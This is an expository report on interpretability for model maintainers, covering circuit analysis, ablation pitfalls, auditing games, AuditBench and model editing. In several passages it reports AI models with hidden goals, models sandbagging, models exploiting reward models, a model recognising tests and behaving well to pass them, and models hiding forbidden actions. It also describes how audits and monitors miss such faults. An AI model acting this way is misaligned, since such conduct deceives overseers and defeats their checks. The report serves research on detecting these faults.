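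The usual tests don't identify a single correct explanation. Two engineers could competently investigate the same fault and reach different explanations, each supported by experiments. This could happen even if, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, a model has one true explanation, which consists of its own internal computations.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in language models as in the XOR network. The team studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. After the words A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the right continuation is D. The team used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and one that mixed all four. For each model and each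 set of words, they searched for a circuit three times on fresh samples, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, starts with every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks and removes those that make little difference to the output.

In the table below, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column compares a circuit's accuracy on a new sample of similar words with its accuracy on its own sample.

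| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on a new sample relative to its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, repeating the search on the same sort of words changed most of the circuit without making it work any worse. The circuits for rare and common words also differed, but connections that appeared in only one frequency band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference phantom specialization. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input determine which ones the search keeps. A maintainer who compared only the diagrams could conclude that the model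 handles rare words separately, and spend days looking for a rare-word fault in connections that are not specific to rare words.

The team also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after a different cue. In these models, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

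However, the circuits are interchangeable only on average. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, so on up to about a fifth of examples, one circuit succeeded where the other failed. A maintainer tracing a single wrong answer therefore can't assume that any circuit with a good average score will explain it.

The scores depend on which connections researchers keep when they test a circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this lenient method with keeping only the selected connections. For the connections common to all five sets of words, the lenient method raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. With the lenient method, a circuit can look nearly complete even if most of the connections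 it needs are missing from the diagram.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation results are harder to interpret if the rest of the network adjusts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups.

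Suppose an attention head adds 3 points directly to the score of the right answer. Without the head, the score should fall by 3. If it falls by only 1, later parts of the network have made up the other 2:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -1 - (-3) = 2$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is switched off. It tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, and also tested other models. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated. A maintainer who switched off such a head and looked only at the final score would underestimate how much the head normally contributes. Switching off a faulty head may also leave some of the fault in place, because other parts now produce it.

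*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The immediate disruption shows that the rest of the brain was relying on the region's activity, but not that the region produces the song. The paper recommends stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. In the three-number example, "these neurons matter" predicts only that the answer will change, while "these neurons hold the running total" predicts that the answer will be 11.

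### Two ways to switch off a neuron

Researchers can switch off a neuron by setting its activation to zero or by resampling, which replaces its activation with one from another input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a case where the two methods gave opposite results. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for which zeroing had a large effect. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to reworded and new questions, so by the usual standards the 12 neurons look like a circuit for capital cities.

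But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly moved, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model needs those values, as a program may need a constant, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other city. Comparing the group with random neurons could not have revealed this.

Yavuz then turned to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether others would have the same effect. To answer the riddle, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz studied similar two-step questions in three smaller models. For each question,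 Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them.

| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons flipped the answer | Fewest neurons needed, by question | Flipped questions with two separate groups that each sufficed |
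|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Here a flip means the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the right one. Random neurons never caused a flip. The full group was rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause the flip alone. There may be more such groups, since Yavuz searched only the 12 chosen neurons.

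Separate groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after looking at some of the results. Part of the pattern may also arise because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn, and two small groups fit into 12 neurons more easily than two large ones. Even so, an explanation that names particular neurons deserves extra suspicion when the answer had only a small lead.

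Replacing the neurons' activations with those from an unrelated two-step question removed a median of 85–92% of the model's preference for the right answer. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the original calculation, whatever replaces it, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the neurons simply store "Simba".

### When the mapping does the work

The difficulties so far arise with fairly simple mappings between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as anyone likes. They proved that a network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, under five conditions:

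- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Most of these are plausible for a language model. A network that has memorised the answer to every sum of three numbers, and never computes the running total $a + b$, shows roughly how the result comes about. Its activation for (2, 3, 4) differs from its activation for any other input, so an elaborate enough mapping can label that activation "running total 5, third number 4". When a tester changes the running total to 7, the mapping supplies the activation for (6, 1, 4), and the network answers 11. The network passes the swap test even though only the mapping did any adding.

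Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one hidden variable, the order of the names. When the mapping was itself a neural network, Pythia models matched this algorithm perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random and they could not do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that gives the right answers. For the model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer mapping worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

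One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the same experiment, their accuracy tracked the model's real ability much more closely. But a strict rule would exclude things that models may well represent nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because simple mappings may miss what the network does, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. They admit that their inclination to trust the linear result rests on intuition.

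The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued earlier that if any mapping is allowed, physical systems implement computations so easily that saying they do means little. Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They accept that, with unlimited mappings, almost every network implements every algorithm for its task, but they argue that not every such implementation explains something. An explanation should help people predict what the system will do in cases they have not examined. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation, and we think the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A mapping fitted to the examples already seen gives no reason to expect this.

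The experiments support the reply. Sutter and colleagues' mapping had low accuracy when tested on sentences with names it had not been trained on. Geiger and colleagues cite a case in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

Generalisation is the right standard for a maintainer, who usually wants to know how the model will handle the next input. But the test cases have to differ in relevant ways from those used to find the explanation. The mappings for untrained models worked on held-out sentences as long as the names were familiar, so holding out a random tenth of the data, which is normal practice in machine learning, would not have shown that they fail on unfamiliar names.

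### The cost of a complete search

If several explanations can pass, a maintainer might want to find them all and choose the smallest. Yavuz could do this for 12 neurons, but 40 neurons have about a trillion subsets. A search limited to small circuits can still be large, since there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons from a thousand.

Even methods better than brute force are unlikely to find circuits efficiently in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves this for networks built like a transformer's MLP blocks. One task it studies is finding a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that reproduces the network's answer to a single input when all other neurons are off. This is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists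 expect. Approximate versions are also hard, and the problem stays hard for shallow networks. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data fail elsewhere.

They also found useful problems that are easy to solve. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the answer and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to that circuit. A maintainer can switch off neurons one by one until the answer changes. The neurons still on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is the indispensable one. Others in the circuit may be superfluous. ACDC works in a similar way, which helps explain why it is fast and why its circuits can contain unnecessary connections.

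These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues see no sign of this in the evidence so far. A maintainer also doesn't always need the smallest circuit, since a slightly larger one is good enough for most purposes if it correctly predicts the effect of a repair.

### What a maintainer can still establish

Some statements about a network are true no matter how many explanations fit it. For example, if changing four neurons makes the model answer "Simba", that remains true even if changing four others would have the same effect. A maintainer can act on such a result as long as the record includes the inputs tested, what replaced the original activations, and how often the change worked. Tests that set activations to zero should also be run with resampled activations, since the two methods can give completely different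 results.

Claims that a behaviour depends on one part alone are much riskier. Someone who disables a circuit to stop a model from giving dangerous advice needs to know that no other circuit produces the same advice. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as one that shares at least one neuron with every circuit sufficient for the behaviour. Ablating a necessary circuit would break all the sufficient ones, but finding it is also NP-hard. In practice, the maintainer has to test the altered model with inputs chosen to bring the advice back, because even a convincing diagram of the disabled circuit can't rule out other circuits that produce it.

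Repeating an analysis helps to separate the stable parts of an explanation from those that arose by chance in the search. In the four larger Pythia models, connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. These included the induction heads, which were already known to take part in copying. It is therefore safer for a maintainer to record that the model copies with these heads than to record a list of several thousand connections. But extracting the circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the task was simple and the models are small by current standards.

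A maintainer can also test explanations against each other. Before running a swap, it helps to write down what at least two of them predict and choose inputs on which the predictions differ, as 11 and 12 did for the running total. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights is an easy extra check. If the explanation fits that network equally well, the mapping probably accounts for the fit. Sometimes two explanations will pass every test the maintainer tries. The choice between them can wait if they predict the same result for the planned repair. Otherwise, the maintainer should try the repair on a copy of the model before releasing the repaired model.

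## Do explanations help people find faults?

An explanation can accurately describe a model and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people a faulty model, showing some of them an explanation, and seeing who notices the fault. Early results were discouraging.

### Pricing apartments and judging dogs

In experiments first released in 2018, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies facts about an apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed numbers and adds up the results. It used either two facts or eight. Some participants could see the calculation, while others saw only the predicted price.

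People who saw the two-fact model's calculation were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not make better use of its advice, and seeing the calculation made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as overpricing an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded people. So the same explanation can help with one maintenance task, predicting what the model will do, and hinder another, noticing its mistakes. A maintainer would be better trained than these participants but would work with a far more complicated model.

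Julius Adebayo and colleagues also found in 2020 that explanations didn't help people find faults. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw each classifier's answers, along with heatmaps of the parts of the photo that had influenced each answer. They failed to identify the defective classifiers from the heatmaps and relied mostly on whether the answers looked right. In 2022 Adebayo and another group of colleagues planted misleading cues in training images and tested three kinds of explanation. The explanations were ineffective when users didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also highlighted a cue that the model wasn't using.

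Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how well people understand single units in vision models. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models showed no sign that larger models or larger training sets made units easier to understand. None of the models did better than InceptionV1, from 2014. This seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1 made nearly all the neurons in its last layer readable. But Cammarata has studied neurons for years and had better tools, while Zimmermann's participants had only a few pictures.

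Expertise doesn't guarantee good explanations. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to explain autoencoder features after testing prompts and steering the model. The researchers' explanations scored 58%, against 82% for an AI agent and 84% for an automated pipeline called Delphi. But Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged that 38% of Delphi's explanations failed, for reasons that included factual errors and poor readability, so the score may not measure what a reader needs.

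### A contest to find a hidden goal

A maintainer of a language model often starts by asking whether anything is wrong with the model at all, which is a vaguer question than any of these participants faced. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a contest in which four teams investigated a model with a secret goal. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, even by exploiting their errors. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and didn't find it. Because the successful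 teams had the training data as well as the weights, their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a rerun of this contest with AI agents, which can start again without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. They had used the same model while developing the agent, so the success rates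 may be inflated.

Auditors did worse in a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, where they had to identify which of five models were hiding some of their abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). They classified one model correctly, and two when they could also train the models. Probes gave some useful signals, but the auditors found them hard to interpret and verify.

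### Fifty-six planted faults

A contest with one faulty model can't show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour comes in four versions because the team taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

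The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
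| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote varied prompts and gave the agent all the replies. The agent did no better using the same techniques without the helper than it did with chat.

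The five tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training.

The best tools may have succeeded partly because of how the team planted the faults. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour probably produces similar text when asked to continue a document, and the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easier half of these models. Across all the models in AuditBench, varied questioning worked better on average than interpretability tools. But on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

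Averages also obscure cases where examining a model's internals helped the agent find the fault. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

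In another case, the features were related to the input and output formats of programming contests. These formats were closely related to the model's fault, which was writing programs that merely returned the expected answers to particular tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one.

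How well these results carry over to real faults is uncertain. The team trained each behaviour into a model directly and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by accident. Some planted faults are also weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. It would be unfair to blame an auditor for missing a fault that seldom appears. However, the main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

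Newer tools may do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. These agents beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark and could succeed without access to the model's training data. All the winning teams in the 2025 contest had that access. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that plain neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

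### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already changed its plans because sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple classifiers. The team's researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged their progress by how accurately an autoencoder's dictionary could reproduce activations using few entries. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, they admit that this measure taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before a dictionary became useful.

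The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from models with autoencoders also went poorly. But the autoencoders did reveal things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

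In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that autoencoders are "pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. A plausible reason is that anyone who can name a concept can collect examples with and without it and train a probe on the difference. An autoencoder's dictionary has only the entries that its training happened to produce, but these can include concepts that nobody has named or collected examples of.

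The team's favourite success story comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misconduct before its release. The measured rate fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. This required neither a dictionary nor a circuit. The rate rose to roughly 8%, exposing a fault that plain questioning had missed. Google DeepMind notes that the main difficulty with such experiments is showing that the steering removed the model's awareness of the test and did not produce the bad behaviour as a side effect.

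Google DeepMind's researchers also had doubts about full reverse engineering, the attempt to explain nearly everything a model computes. They were concerned about copying errors and self-repair, and also that most methods study how a model produces one token, while the behaviour that worries people now often takes place over long written reasoning and many tool calls. The team therefore starts with a practical task and the simplest method that might work, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and tries complicated methods only if simple ones fail.

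When Anthropic's researchers changed their priorities a year later, they gave partly different reasons. Lindsey explains that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to find out why they did so.

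So the Anthropic team needs to look inside models before it has a complete account of how they work. It already bases monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. That seems right, given how many false claims the text contains.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Both teams now concentrate on questions that a partial explanation can answer. In a companion post, Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that puts a security hole into important monitoring code. Investigators would want to know whether the model acted maliciously or was confused, and they can gather evidence for and against each answer. The post describes interpretability as good at providing such insights but "weak at being complete or precise", so the team no longer aims to prove that a model is safe.

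Before releasing a model that could do serious harm, maintainers would also like to know that no part of it will behave dangerously under conditions they haven't tried. Solving incidents can't establish that, however many they solve, but a complete and correct account of the model's computation might. Such an account is a remote prospect, as is any other way to get the same assurance.

The choice of practical tasks can also mislead, because researchers plant faults they can imagine, and the methods that find those faults fastest look best. Google DeepMind recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It still wants to judge reverse engineering, which it calls one bet among several, by its practical results. A defender of reverse engineering could reply that this standard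 is unfair to work whose main benefit would come at the end.

The difficulty may also be smaller than the teams thought. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable as they are, researchers can skip the dictionaries, study the network directly and have AI agents run the experiments at scale. Some of the disappointing results with dictionaries would then be weak evidence about whether reverse engineering can work.

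*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, includes two skeptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure can't be a measurement, because there is no agreed unit of understanding. But readable neurons would not be enough in any case. Even the tiny one-layer model that researchers split into readable parts had more useful connections than it had weights. The evidence supports continuing the work, as long as no safety plan depends on finishing it soon.

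### When an AI agent reads the explanation

In AuditBench and many other recent tests, the reader of the explanation was an AI agent. Agents are also starting to do this work in practice, since large models have more parts than people could inspect. Google DeepMind's team uses language models to search transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour, and suggests that agents could investigate suspicious actions more cheaply than people. The person responsible for the model then receives a report.

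Like the people pricing apartments, agents can do worse with more information. AuditBench agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on these false leads. Anthropic also found that agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor, or the reverse.

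Someone who reads an agent's report is like a manager whose engineer has found a bug. The manager may have good reason to believe the engineer, but lacks what Naur called the theory of the program, and so has to go back to the engineer with every new question. Relying on the engineer may be enough for a routine repair, provided the manager can check the important claims.

Claims about behaviour are the easiest to check. If an agent reports that a model praises the work of Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, anyone can submit the same draft under several affiliations and compare the replies. Claims about internal causes are harder to check. The agent's record should be complete enough for a person or a second agent to repeat the experiment, and the agent should predict the result of an intervention it hasn't tried. Confirmation from a different kind of tool is stronger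 evidence than a second result from the same tool, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings this way.

A report that the agent found nothing is the hardest to check. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and that an agent finds such faults 42% of the time, as the pooled agents did in the rerun of the 2025 contest, and never raises a false alarm. Then the chance that a model with a clean report is faulty is

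$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.58}{0.2 \times 0.58 + 0.8} \approx 0.13$$

The report lowered the risk only from 20% to 13%. Real auditors also raise false alarms. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' contest, they flagged all three benign models.

A maintainer who relies on an AI agent's report needs to know the agent's record on faults that other people planted, and on models with no planted fault. The agent and the person who reads its report can also be tested together. Anthropic described such a test in January 2026, in which a human auditor worked with an AI agent to predict which of five models were saboteurs. Three of them were. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the test covers only the basic case. Harder tests would give a more useful error rate, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

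## Can a maintainer change one behaviour without disturbing others?

After a person or an agent finds a fault, a maintainer has to correct it without breaking anything else. Programmers check a repair with regression tests, which rerun cases that worked before. They can also list the code that calls a changed function, so they know where to look for damage. Nobody can make such a list for a neural network, so a maintainer who wants to change one behaviour has to choose a method that limits the effect on others, and still test widely.

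### Overwriting one fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME, which changes a fact by altering a single weight matrix. To find where a model recalls a fact, they gave GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered correctly. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Restoring MLP activations had the most effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

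ROME treats the last matrix $W$ of such an MLP as a lookup table. The input is a key $k$, which roughly stands for the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value that carries what the model knows about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the maintainer first computes the tower's key $k_*$, averaged over several contexts, and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". The new matrix must turn $k_*$ into $v_*$ exactly, while changing the values of all other keys as little as possible in total squared distance. The solution is:

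$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, and it records which directions other keys use heavily. Any other key $k$ receives a share of the same change:

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Suppose keys have only two entries, $k_*$ is (1, 1), and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means other keys use the first entry more. The key (1, 0) then gets a share of 0.2 and the key (0, 1) gets 0.8. If the method ignored $C$, both would get 0.5. ROME moves the disturbance to where it affects fewer keys, but can't remove it. Only keys with a share of exactly zero stay unchanged.

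The edits were fairly narrow in Meng and colleagues' own tests. On reworded prompts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original about 96% of the time. On prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other landmarks in Paris, it gave the correct answer the higher probability about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit.

### What the edit leaves behind

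In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores facts, as ROME's success seemed to confirm. They edited the same facts at many different layers. If the tracing experiment had found the right place, edits should have worked best in the layers where restoring activations had helped most, but edit success and the tracing results were practically unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, but once the layer was known, the tracing result barely improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed. They tried several variants of the editing task, and only one showed a relation, which was weak.

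A plausible reason is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, a programmer can correct a wrong total in the function that prints it, but every other function that uses the total will still get the wrong one.

In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, giving a person a different father should also change who the person's siblings are. The editing methods often failed to make these further changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness with questions that need two steps. After an edit to the name of the British prime minister, a model could usually give the new name, but it usually failed when asked whom the prime minister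 was married to. In a well-designed database, by contrast, each fact has one entry and the program works out what follows from it, so a correction reaches everything that depends on it.

Some single edits also wrecked the whole model, which many researchers took to be a limitation of ROME. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced the collapses to a bug in the published code, which used the averaged key in one part of the formula and an unaveraged key in another. The collapses disappeared when the code used the same key throughout.

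Newer methods try to protect existing knowledge more strictly. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, confines each change to directions that existing keys hardly use. But easy tests can overstate how well an editing method works. Wanli Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that methods with reported scores of about 97% scored only 38.5% under realistic conditions. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token as it answered and stopped it at the correct length. When Yang and colleagues made a thousand edits in sequence, the methods failed badly.

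Researchers had dismissed ordinary fine-tuning as a poor way to edit facts. Later that year Yang's group found that it had performed badly mostly because earlier studies trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next. When the group instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in normal training, they could make 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability.

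Editing a single fact looks no safer in light of the 2026 evidence. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to edit one fact, and some edits that had seemed clean left a model prone to political tangents. Overwriting may also hide an old fact but leave it recoverable. A maintainer with one new fact to add would probably do better to put it in the prompt, and one with thousands can fine-tune the model.

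### Deleting what a classifier should ignore

A model's fault is often that it relies on the wrong evidence. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues repaired a classifier with this problem. It used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to decide from short biographies whether a person was a professor or a nurse. Because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, the classifier learned to rely mostly on gender.

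The usual remedy is to add female professors and male nurses to the data. Marks and colleagues assumed that no such examples were available. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's decisions, and a person read texts that activated each feature. The person judged 55 of the features irrelevant to predicting profession, for instance because they promoted words associated with women. The team switched those features off and, in a further step, retrained the small classifier on the remaining activations. They tested each version on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

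| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on data that had been deliberately withheld from it. The readable labels were part of the repair, because a person used them to decide which features to remove. Switching off random features had no effect.

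The conditions were favourable, though. The classifier had one narrow job, and anyone would agree that gender should not affect its answer. It didn't matter whether the deleted features also helped the language model choose pronouns, because nobody was using this copy to write text. A chatbot needs to represent gender for many legitimate purposes, so deleting the same 55 features from it could do more harm than the bias does. The method also relies on a person to recognise irrelevant features, which would be harder in a field where experts disagree about what counts as evidence.

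### Steering as a temporary repair

Steering does not change a model's weights, so a maintainer can turn it on for one purpose and then turn it off. Anthropic's researchers used it temporarily to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the measured rate of misconduct rose. The higher rate was closer to the model's true behaviour, so steering had made the test more accurate. The version that customers used did not need the change.

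According to Google DeepMind, better data is often enough to correct a fault, but steering suited this case because test scenarios that a capable model can't distinguish from real use are very difficult to write, and will probably become more so. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did not beat the vector from a single pair of prompts.

Steering is less attractive as a permanent repair. The added direction acts on every text, including those where the model already behaved well, and Hewitt's experiments showed that the same direction can have different effects at different strengths.

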